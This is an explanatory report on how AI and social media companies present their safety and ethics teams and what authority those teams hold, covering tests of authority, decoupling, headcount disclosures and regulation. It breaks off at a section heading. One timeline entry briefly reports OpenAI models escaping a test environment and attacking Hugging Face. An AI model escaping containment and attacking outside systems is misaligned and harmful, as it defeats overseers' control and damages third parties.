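# Safety and ethics teams in AI companies: how they are presented and what authority they hold

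## What safety and ethics teams are, and how to tell whether they have authority

Most large AI companies employ people to find and reduce the harm their products might do. Executives mention these teams to lawmakers, investors and job candidates. Outsiders can see that the teams exist and can usually read some of what they publish, but it is much harder to see what the teams are allowed to decide. A team that can stop a product and a team that can only write a memo about it could look identical on a company's website.

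Ethics teams, often called responsible AI teams, work on the harms of present products, such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. They spread in the late 2010s. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, lists Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon among the companies that had set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Members spend their time checking whether a system works equally well for different groups of users, writing the documentation that accompanies a model, building tools that other engineers can reuse, and attending many meetings with product teams. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe the common tactic of attaching an ethics checklist to a company's existing privacy review. Not everyone who does this work belongs to an ethics team. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*,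 interviewed people with titles like "Researcher" and "Program Manager", some in dedicated responsible AI teams and others in groups that police content or protect elections.

Catastrophic-risk safety teams study large-scale harm from advanced AI, including AI helping people with weapons and humans losing control of AI systems. They build tests of whether a model can, for example, give real help to someone making a pathogen or break into a computer network. They run these tests on unreleased models and design safeguards. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a team called Preparedness assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and worked out how to contain them, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Such teams are usually in or near the research division, because the unreleased models are there.

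Trust and safety teams, also called integrity teams, are older and began at online platforms. They write and enforce the rules on content, accounts and abuse, which means reviewing reported posts, removing networks of fake accounts and responding to the police. Companies tend to place them with operations, policy or legal staff, and to hire contractors for much of the reviewing. AI companies now have them too, to deal with, for example, customers who use a chatbot for fraud. The three kinds of team overlap, since each has some responsibility for misuse.

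A team of any of these kinds can be a reputational asset, meaning that its existence improves how outsiders see the company, whatever else it does. This gives companies an incentive to have one. Green notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft have both warned in filings to the US securities regulator that products people consider unethical could hurt their reputation and finances. A team can help a company's reputation and still do real work, just as an airline's mechanics really do repair its planes even though a name for careful maintenance attracts customers. A better test of a team's authority is whether it can stop a product, as a mechanic might ground a plane.

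The lack of a team also doesn't prove that nobody is managing the risk. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability. According to a Financial Times report that OpenAI disputes, the company had disbanded Preparedness, the team responsible for catching that kind of risk, only weeks earlier.

### Five tests of authority

More specific questions do better. Each of these has an answer that somebody could in principle check.

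1. Does the team hold a decision right over releases? A decision right is the recognized power to settle a question, as opposed to the chance to give advice on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules for testing its most capable models, shows how much hangs on the wording. In the April 2025 version an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. That committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit. On paper, then, the power to say no belongs to executives and directors, and the people who run the tests supply the advice. Ethics bodies have generally had less than that. Green describes them as lacking any authority to veto projects. (A veto that nobody has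 ever used is hard to read. It may be empty, or product teams may be fixing problems early because they know it is there.)

2. Does it control a budget? For catastrophic-risk research the part of the budget that counts is often computing power, since experiments on a large model need the same scarce chips that product teams want. An allotment that an executive can take back in a busy month is closer to a favor than a budget.

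3. Does it have access to information? Staff cannot object to what they have not heard about. It matters whether they see a model weeks before launch or the night before, and whether incident reports reach them at all. The same test works for outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.

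4. Are its members free to publish and speak? Some secrecy is sensible, because nobody wants instructions for a pathogen in a conference paper. But Google told researchers, in a passage Green quotes, to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its technologies and products, and it is hard to see what danger that averts. Restrictions on speech also thin out the evidence on the other four tests. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 professionals and got 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers.

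5. Do the team and its members have protection from removal? The thing to find out is whether executives can dismiss an objector, or dissolve the whole group, without answering to anyone outside management. A dismissal does not settle this by itself. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Both statements could be true. For this test it matters who judged the case, and whether the researchers could appeal to anyone else.

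These tests depend on one another. A veto is of little use to a team that learns of a launch only when it is announced, and a researcher with full access but no job security may keep quiet about what she finds. The tests also measure only authority, which is narrower than influence. A committee can use its veto badly, and a well-liked engineer with no formal power can talk a colleague out of a bad idea.

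A company's description of its own rules is evidence of what the rules are, but much weaker evidence of what happens when following them would cost a quarter's revenue. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that would apply to his own committee.

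### Decoupling

Sociologists studied the gap between an organization's formal structure and its behavior long before AI companies existed. In the classic account, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures, including safety departments, because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. These structures bring legitimacy, which brings money, staff and some protection when things go wrong. But they often interfere with daily work. The stable solution, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, is to keep both the structures and the work but loosen the link between them. Managers inspect little, leave goals vague and trust the professionals to do their jobs.

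Meyer and Rowan did not see decoupling as simple fraud, because people inside a decoupled organization mostly act in good faith, which can make them work hard to live up to the official story. Meyer and Rowan declined to say whether decoupling was bad for society overall.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, large American companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control. They could do so by announcing a stock repurchase program, in which a company spends spare cash buying back its own shares. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed such programs over six years and found that some companies bought the shares,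 while at others the formally adopted plan stayed largely symbolic.

In means–ends decoupling, an organization carries out a policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Corporate privacy work may be an example. Privacy staff write assessments and fill in forms, but the legal scholar Ari Waldman, whose research Ahlawat and colleagues summarize, argues that these procedures protect consumers only weakly because companies keep privacy staff away from most product decisions.

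Bromley and Powell think the means–ends gap is now the more common and the more consequential one. Outsiders demand more transparency than they used to, so a company that ignores its own policy risks a scandal and has good reason to at least formally comply. This makes problems at an AI company harder for outsiders to spot. A reporter can discover that a lab skipped its promised safety tests, but if the lab runs them all on time, its records will look in order even if the tests could not detect the danger or the results could not change the launch date. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this kind of decoupling, partly because its outcomes are hard to measure.

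Bromley and Powell also expect organizations in this position to become more complex internally and to reform themselves perpetually. That sounds like the AI companies, which have layers of committees and reorganize repeatedly, but it is weak evidence because technology companies constantly reorganize everything, including sales and engineering.

A gap of either kind is weak evidence of motive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were deliberate, while others arose unplanned when parts of a company responded locally without coordination.

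### The ethics-washing criticism and a reply

Critics of the industry often accuse companies of ethics-washing, which Green defines as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behavior. They point out that the published principles are vague. A 2019 analysis found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines around the world that agreed on broad values such as fairness and transparency, but agreement is easy when nobody has to say what fairness requires in a particular product. Critics also point out that the principles are mostly unenforced, and that staff who want to be heard learn to propose ethical improvements that also make money. Ethics-washing gives the company time without binding rules.

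The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. His task was to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he says industry representatives had them taken out. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Others in the field replied that he had oversimplified and left out many sincere people. Both accounts concern advisory groups and university research, so although they show companies using ethics talk strategically, they don't show what an ethics team inside a company can do.

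The best reply to the criticism accepts most of it but adds that even a company that set up its ethics team for appearances has hired people who care about the subject and given them an official commitment to cite in meetings. Where a rule is loose, someone has to decide what it means in each case. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on a line of research in which insiders use that discretion, build alliances and gradually turn a symbolic commitment into a real one. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs". On this view, decoupling leaves insiders some freedom to act. Green and Pham (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, introduce an article in which the legal scholar Elettra Bietti looks for a middle position between "ethics-washing" and "ethics-bashing".

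Influence through persuasion depends on individuals. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethics problems did so at considerable personal risk. Whatever they win by persuasion can be lost when they leave the company, while a formal right to make decisions would remain.

### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- June 2018: After staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published principles for AI.
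- December 2020: Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on elections, and moved the staff to other groups.
- December 2020 to February 2021: Google forced out Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, co-leads of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper. (Google called Gebru's exit a resignation.)
- November 2022: Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, laid off about half the staff, including most of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms.
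- March 2023: Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team and kept its separate Office of Responsible AI.
- July 2023: OpenAI created the Superalignment team, for controlling future AI systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was back within five days.
- November 2023: Meta split up its Responsible AI team.
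- May 2024: OpenAI dissolved Superalignment as its two leaders left, and told former staff it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements.
- May 2024: OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to its full board.
- September 2024: The committee finished its first review, and the company published OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.
- October 2024: OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI.
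- February 2026: Safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported.
- July 2026: OpenAI merged safety into research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.
- August 2026: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face; OpenAI told TNW that the team still existed.
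- September 2026: An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the AI race, and key staff still at the company endorsed it publicly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
- September 2026: Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board.
- October 2026: Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired published their letter to its leadership.
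- November 2026: OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first on-site outside assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
- November 2026: The company described its controls on models from training to release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

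## The earlier case of social media trust and safety teams

Lawmakers asked social media companies about their safety staff years before they asked AI companies. The companies usually answered with a headcount. Because of leaks and regulators, outsiders can now compare some of those answers with what was happening inside the companies.

### How headcount became the answer

In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company would hire 3,000 people to join the 4,500 who already reviewed posts that users had reported. Facebook did not say whether the new hires would be employees or contractors, according to Popular Science's *Facebook is hiring 3000 new content monitors*.

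That fall, senators questioned the company about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook promised them it would double its safety and security staff, including contract workers, to 20,000 by the end of 2018, The Independent reported. This category was much wider than post reviewers, and when the count reached 15,000 in 2018, it included engineers and data analysts, according to the BBC's *Who's policing Facebook?*. At least 7,500 of the 15,000 were reviewers, most of whom worked for contracting firms such as Accenture. Facebook therefore had about as many reviewers as Zuckerberg had promised the year before, although the staff total it now quoted was twice as large.

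The number of people Facebook said were working on safety kept rising. In a December update to the post *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018), Facebook's vice president of operations, put the total at over 30,000 and said about half were reviewers. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the total was 20,000 by 2018, 35,000 by 2020 and over 40,000 by 2022 (Meta, 2024). The two figures for 2018 differ by at least 10,000, perhaps because they refer to different months, but an outsider has no way to tell.

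On January 31, 2024, the committee questioned five chief executives about the sexual exploitation of children online. Senator Thom Tillis asked each of them roughly how many people they had looking at abusive images around the clock. *Transcript* (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, 2024) records their replies, and some of the companies later added detail in writing.

| Company | Figure | Whom it covered, as far as the company said |
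|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 40,000 | Everyone in "safety and security", including reviewers, engineers and security experts |
| TikTok | 40,000 | Trust and safety professionals worldwide |
| X (formerly Twitter) | About 2,300 | Trust and safety and content moderation worldwide, with no split between employees and contractors |
| Snap | About 2,000 | Trust and safety and content moderation |
| Discord | "Hundreds" | In 2023: 90 full-time trust and safety staff, about 75 employees on other teams and about 250 agents at outside firms |

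Few of these answers fit the question. Zuckerberg told Tillis that "most of" Meta's 40,000 safety people were looking at the images, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier disclosures. In 2018 about half of the safety staff were reviewers, and Meta (2022) said its partner firms employed over 15,000 reviewers. Tillis had asked for rough numbers, so Zuckerberg may have been guessing. TikTok was also inconsistent. When House members asked in 2023 how many employees moderated content for the United States, TikTok (2023) answered more than 40,000 people. Its chief executive gave the Senate the same number a year later for the whole world.

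The committee's written questions asked for more detail, and some companies gave much more than others. Senator Dick Durbin, the chairman, asked X to separate employees from contractors. X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024) gave the single figure of 2,300 and called the budget confidential. Meta said it did not "segment out" its child-safety staff. TikTok (2024) repeated its figure of 40,000 and declined to give a child-safety budget. Discord had by far the fewest safety staff in the group, but its *Questions for the Record* (2024) listed its full-time trust and safety staff for every year since 2019, when there were 22, and said that 18 employees and 158 outside agents worked directly on child safety. Meta very likely had the resources to produce a similar table.

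The companies had been even less forthcoming at an earlier hearing, in September 2022. Senator Gary Peters pressed Meta, TikTok and two other companies for the number of employees who worked full-time on trust and safety, and all four refused to say, according to MediaWell. They were willing to give a large number, but only for a loosely defined group.

Spending is a slightly better measure than headcount because its unit stays the same from year to year. Meta told the committee that it had spent about $6 billion on safety and security in 2022 and $5 billion in 2023, a year of layoffs, yet its safety and security headcount stayed at around 40,000 in both years. *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2024) gives only the $5 billion figure and a total of over $20 billion since 2016.

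None of these figures measured what safety staff could get the company to do. Senator Lindsey Graham said at the hearing that internal emails showed Meta had decided against hiring 45 people who could have policed its platforms better. Senator Marsha Blackburn described emails from 2021 in which Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, wrote to Zuckerberg in support of a plan for users' wellbeing. By her account, the plan lost out to "various other pressures and priorities". If the senators read the emails correctly, a company with tens of thousands of safety workers turned down a request for a few dozen more, even though one of its most senior people supported it. Platformer's *The Senate blasts tech CEOs over child safety* reports that, before the hearing, Meta's former head of youth policy had included the number of people working on the problem in a published list of "red herrings" to watch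 for.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team had about 300 people who watched for misuse of the platform around elections. According to Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, the team was at the center of disputed decisions about posts by politicians, including President Donald Trump. In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team and moved its members to other parts of the company.

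After the 2020 US presidential election, Trump's supporters disputed the result and organized on Facebook in "Stop the Steal" groups. On January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Fortune (2021) reported from leaked documents that Facebook had dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December 2020, although its election war room ran until after the inauguration.

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team. She told *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that the break-up was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest what it would take to keep the platform from being dangerous, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021). Senators made the same complaint in a letter to Zuckerberg, reproduced by Vote Smart, and added that Facebook had turned off election safeguards out of concern that they were limiting the platform's growth.

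Facebook responded that it had "more than 40 teams" and over 35,000 people working on safety and security, according to the statement in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*. The company also said that it had adjusted its emergency measures as signals from the platform and from law enforcement changed, that it had kept the ones it needed through February, and that calling their removal the reason for January 6 was wrong. In the same month as the statement, Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) updated the number of people to more than 40,000.

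The specific defense deserves some weight, because a riot has many causes and nobody can know what would have happened with the team intact. Facebook's internal analysis blamed staff's focus on individual rule-breaking posts, which led them to miss the harm done by the network of groups as a whole. That mistake did not depend on the reorganization, and an intact team might have made it too. But the civic integrity team existed to spot that sort of pattern around an election. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a compilation by a campaign group critical of the company, quotes a TIME article saying that the break-up made it harder to respond effectively to January 6. The compilation also puts the later cut in core election staff at 80 percent.

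The 35,000 figure does not answer Haugen's complaint, which was about the loss of a group with one task and its own managers. Civic integrity made up less than 1 percent of that number, and its members kept their jobs when Facebook spread them across other teams, so the break-up would not have changed the total. Facebook's headcount rose over the year in which it broke up the group.

### Twitter after October 2022

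The cuts at Twitter were cruder. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and within days laid off about half of its staff, including most of a small group called Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury. In 2021 the group had published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm favored white people over Black people and women over men, and the company largely stopped using it. The group did well on two of the tests in the previous section, since it could publish unflattering results and the product changed. But despite that record, it had no protection from removal by a new owner.

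The trust and safety staff shrank as well. Wagner (2023) reported in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* that Musk made another round of cuts in January 2023. A year later, X announced a new moderation office in Texas with 100 staff, days before Yaccarino, its chief executive by then, was due to appear before the Senate, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* (2024). At the hearing, Yaccarino said that X had increased its trust and safety staff by at least 10 percent over the previous 14 months.

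By then a regulator had already published a different number. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who oversees online safety there, can require a company to answer questions by legal notice, and had sent one to X. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* came out in January 2024 and gave the following changes since Musk's purchase, all from the company's own answers:

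- Trust and safety staff worldwide: down by a third.
- Safety engineers: down by 80 percent.
- Moderators whom the company employed directly: down by more than half.
- Public policy staff worldwide: down by almost 80 percent.

Yaccarino's 10 percent and the regulator's one third could both be accurate. Yaccarino measured growth over the fourteen months before the hearing, which began at the end of November 2022, after Musk had already made the first and largest cuts. The breakdown by role is more useful than either total because engineers build the tools that find abusive posts, and a company that lost four fifths of them could still report a fairly large headcount if it kept most of its contract reviewers.

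X reasonably argued for judging it by results instead of staff numbers. It suspended 12.4 million accounts for violating its rules on child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million the year before, and credited new automated tools. If software does the work better, a smaller staff may be enough. But Yaccarino also testified that X had begun to remove accounts that merely engaged with such material, so the two years are not quite comparable. The increase could also mean there were more offenders. Knowing whether children were safer would require an estimate of how much abusive material X was missing, which X did not give.

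### What European law makes platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and state how many moderators they use, with separate figures for internal and external staff and a breakdown by language. The language figures matter because a company with thousands of moderators may have very few who can read a threat in Latvian. Durbin asked X for the split between internal and external staff but did not get it.

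At first each company used its own format, so comparing their reports was nearly impossible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) imposed a standard template from July 2025, and companies published the first reports in the new format in February 2026. According to the European Commission, it is now easy to compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make in areas such as scams or the protection of minors.

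Recent figures suggest that staff numbers are becoming a poorer guide to how much moderation happens. In its early 2026 report, TikTok said automated systems had dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content before any person looked at it, and that 97.6 percent of those automated decisions later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Even at that accuracy, TikTok's 112 million reported removals would include about 2.5 million automated mistakes. People now work mostly on appeals and hard cases, after the automated systems have acted.

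Moderation can also fall because a company changes its rules. Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025, according to a study by the group Digitalt Ansvar cited in the Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. The study attributes the fall to changes in Meta's policies and approach, which a count of moderators might not show.

The reports are also limited because they count moderators. That count would mostly exclude a team like civic integrity, which studied how the whole platform behaved around an election.

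### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and focus its automated systems on severe violations, leaving lesser ones until a user reported them. Zuckerberg said Meta was making the changes because the old systems made too many mistakes and removed too much legitimate speech. Mistaken removals were a real problem, and a company could sincerely decide that it had been policing too much. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to remind Zuckerberg that in 2018 he had said Facebook should not be settling so many questions of speech and safety by itself.

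A less noticed change affected work more like that of AI safety teams. For years, Meta had required staff to review the privacy and safety risks of new features before release. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, along with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. That could well be sensible, since most app updates are trivial, but someone still has to identify the risky features, and the new system leaves much of that job to the people who want to launch them.

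### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

When an AI company reports how many safety staff it has, the same questions apply as for social media companies: whether the number includes contractors or engineers who spend an afternoon a week on safety, and how many of the people counted have the authority to delay work. Social media companies rarely answered such questions until someone with legal authority asked.

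The break-up of Facebook's civic integrity team is only a partial precedent for AI companies. Facebook moved the staff elsewhere and said the work went on, and Meta did much the same with its Responsible AI team in 2023. But an elections team looked dispensable once the vote was over, at least until the next one, and AI companies have no equivalent point at which the risk seems to have passed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team just as the danger it studied was growing, though OpenAI disputes the report.

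The biggest difference is that moderators mostly act on individual posts that are already public, in enormous numbers, while catastrophic-risk teams advise on a few very large decisions, mostly before anyone outside the company has used the model. Twice as many moderators can review roughly twice as many posts, so headcount, however badly companies define it, does measure review capacity. Doubling the number of people who test a model may turn up more problems, but it doesn't give any of them the power to delay the launch. The number of safety staff is therefore even less informative about an AI company than it was about Facebook.

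(The line isn't perfectly clean. AI companies also watch for misuse after release and ban accounts, and that part of the job is ordinary trust and safety work. Meta's feature reviews, meanwhile, came before release.)

Outsiders can also find mistakes more easily on a social media platform. In his questions to X, Durbin cited journalists at NBC News and researchers at Stanford who had found child abuse material, or advertisements for it, just by looking at the platform. Nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

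Moderators have an authority that AI safety researchers often lack. A contractor at Accenture could decide in seconds to take down a post, but could not change how Facebook recommended groups or ranked posts, which is where the company's internal analysis located the harm before January 6. An AI safety researcher who finds something alarming in a new model usually needs a decision about the whole product, and social media companies reserved such decisions for their executives.

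## What companies tell governments and investors about their safety staff

Governments have questioned AI companies about safety many times since 2023, but have seldom asked how many people work on it. The companies have mostly described their committees, reviews and training courses. Microsoft published a headcount in 2024, which lets outsiders judge how informative such a number is.

### Summits and Senate letters

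Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. It listed nine subjects, including model testing, cybersecurity, controls on training data and research into the risks of AI. Staffing was not on the list, so a company could address all nine without disclosing how many people would carry out its policies or whom they reported to.

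Some companies brought up their teams anyway. OpenAI announced Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, a few days before the summit and presented it as part of its contribution. But the summit set up no way for governments to track whether a team grew, shrank or closed. It left no official record that could settle the later dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness.

Altman had given the US Senate a different measure in May 2023, when he testified that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. That figure at least applies to a particular model, so outsiders can compare it with the time a company spends testing its next one. But it doesn't show how many people did the testing or whether their findings could have changed the release date.

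In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman after news reports about how OpenAI treated its safety work and its departing staff. They asked twelve questions, on subjects including computing power for safety research, contracts that restrained former employees, outside testing, and whether government agencies could examine the next model before its release. They did not ask for a count of safety staff. This was arguably an improvement on the social media hearings, since computing power and freedom to speak bear more directly on a team's authority than headcount does. OpenAI replied within about ten days with an account of its policies and commitments, most of which, unlike a headcount, could be judged only later, when they became inconvenient to keep.

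### Microsoft's 400 people

Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in May 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), the company said its responsible AI team had grown from 350 to 400 people in 2023 and that more than half worked on responsible AI full-time. Gizmodo reported an increase of 16.6 percent, which would put the total at about 408.

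Microsoft had roughly 221,000 employees in mid-2023, so the 400 people were about one in 550 of its staff. If half of them worked on responsible AI full-time, about one employee in 1,100 did so.

That comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because many of its employees sell software or run data centers and have little to do with building AI. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compares the 400 people only with Microsoft's AI employees, using an outside estimate of 7,133 in March 2023. It assumes that the 400 did the work of about 300 full-time staff and arrives at 4 percent.

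| Whom to count | Share of all 221,000 employees | Share of 7,133 AI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the team (400) | 0.18% | 5.6% |
| Full-time equivalents, as the advocacy group assumed (300) | 0.14% | 4.2% |
| Full-time staff only (about 200) | 0.09% | 2.8% |

The percentage changes by a factor of two depending on who is counted, and by a factor of about 31 depending on the base used. A critic and a Microsoft lobbyist could each quote a correct percentage from this table and leave very different impressions.

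The middle row's total of 300 full-time equivalents also depends on a guess that the other 200 of the 400 people spend half their time on responsible AI. If they spent half a day a week on it, the total would be 220, or about 3 percent of AI employees. At four days a week, it would be 360, or 5 percent. All of these totals are consistent with the phrase "more than half."

The total also doesn't show what changed during the year. Some of the people Microsoft added were new hires, and others were existing employees who took on new duties or changed jobs inside the company. But growth in the total may understate the increase in effort. In May 2023 Microsoft said that only about a third of its nearly 350 responsible AI people worked on it full-time. That would be around 120 full-time staff, compared with more than 200 by the time of the report. Microsoft's total rose even though it had dissolved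 its ethics and society team in March 2023, just as Facebook's rose when it broke up its civic integrity team.

The Center for AI Policy found that Microsoft's account of its responsible AI work included speeding up discoveries in the natural sciences and building an add-in to help Excel users check code that AI had written. The group thought the add-in sounded more like market research than safety research. That seems a bit harsh, since a tool that helps people catch a model's errors has some safety value, but few outsiders who read the figure of 400 people would expect their work to include an Excel add-in.

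The group also searched the report for words connected with extreme risks. "Catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear" did not appear, and "hack" appeared once, in a reference to a hackathon. This suggests that few of the 400 were working on catastrophic risks, or at least that Microsoft did not think the work worth describing. However, a word search is a crude test, and this one was run by an advocacy group worried about extreme risks. Nine months later Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets rules for models that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

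### Counting reviews

In the parts of its next two reports about staff, Microsoft described the organization but did not give its size. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) sets out a hierarchy with a Responsible AI Council at the top, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council includes vice presidents responsible for their own parts of the business. Below them, division leads run the process, and "champions" in product groups help colleagues follow the rules. A central Office of Responsible AI advises everyone and manages reviews of sensitive products.

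The numbers in this part of the report concern training. By January 2025, 99 percent of employees had completed a company ethics course that covered responsible AI, and seven optional learning sessions drew a combined attendance of 6,798. These are respectable figures, but they measure attendance. A 99 percent completion rate is what means–ends decoupling would look like from outside, since a company can carry out its training policy almost perfectly without knowing whether the training changed any product. (It's also what a good training program would look like.)

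Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is more informative because it gives figures for work on actual products. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. It also conducted more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which include systems that could affect someone's access to health care or cause serious injury. Its red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, ran over 100 operations.

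The number of reviews is better evidence of authority than headcount, because a reviewer might be able to delay a launch. But the totals don't show how many products reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for changes. Even if Microsoft had approved all 2,500, that wouldn't show whether reviewers lacked the power to refuse or had no reason to use it.

A headcount would have been useful here. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews average about 48 a week, which 200 reviewers could handle comfortably but five could not. Sensitive-use cases are also becoming more frequent. Microsoft has processed over 1,900 since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the most recent year. Without knowing how many people handle them, an outsider can't tell whether each case now gets more attention or less.

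For some of the sorting, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to check that these assessments are right. The system relies on the people filling in the form to recognize a risky feature, as does the one Meta planned for its product reviews in 2025.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

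Two newer sets of rules require the largest AI developers to describe how they manage severe risks. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, whose main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it follows its own procedures.

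SB 53 sets no minimum number of safety staff and does not require companies to disclose how many they have or what they spend. A company could describe its governance in some detail without revealing how many people run it. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A badly inflated headcount might violate that ban, but a company could avoid this by not publishing a headcount.

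The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to assign clear responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the board down to the teams doing the work. Management must also make sure that the people with those responsibilities have suitable staff, money, access to information and computing power.

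That list covers two of the five tests in the opening section, budget and access to information. However, the code requires only that the amounts be appropriate to the risk. It sets no ratio of safety staff to other staff and does not require companies to publish a number. The European regulator receives a company's full framework, while the public may get only a summary, so the regulator could know much more about the company's resources than its customers do.

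The EU could have asked AI companies to report how many safety staff they have, as it already does for content moderators under its Digital Services Act. The code may omit this figure because an AI safety worker is harder to define than a moderator, but the EU could have asked each company to give its own definition along with the number.

Rules of this kind can change what a company discloses without changing what it does. Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework in early 2026, partly to match new regulations, and disclosed more about its red teaming, its use of outside evaluators and its internal reporting. It also acknowledged that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Keeping the same policy is reasonable if the earlier practice was sound. Outsiders now know more about Microsoft's procedures, but the longer document isn't evidence that the safety staff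 gained anything.

### Anthropic's message to investors

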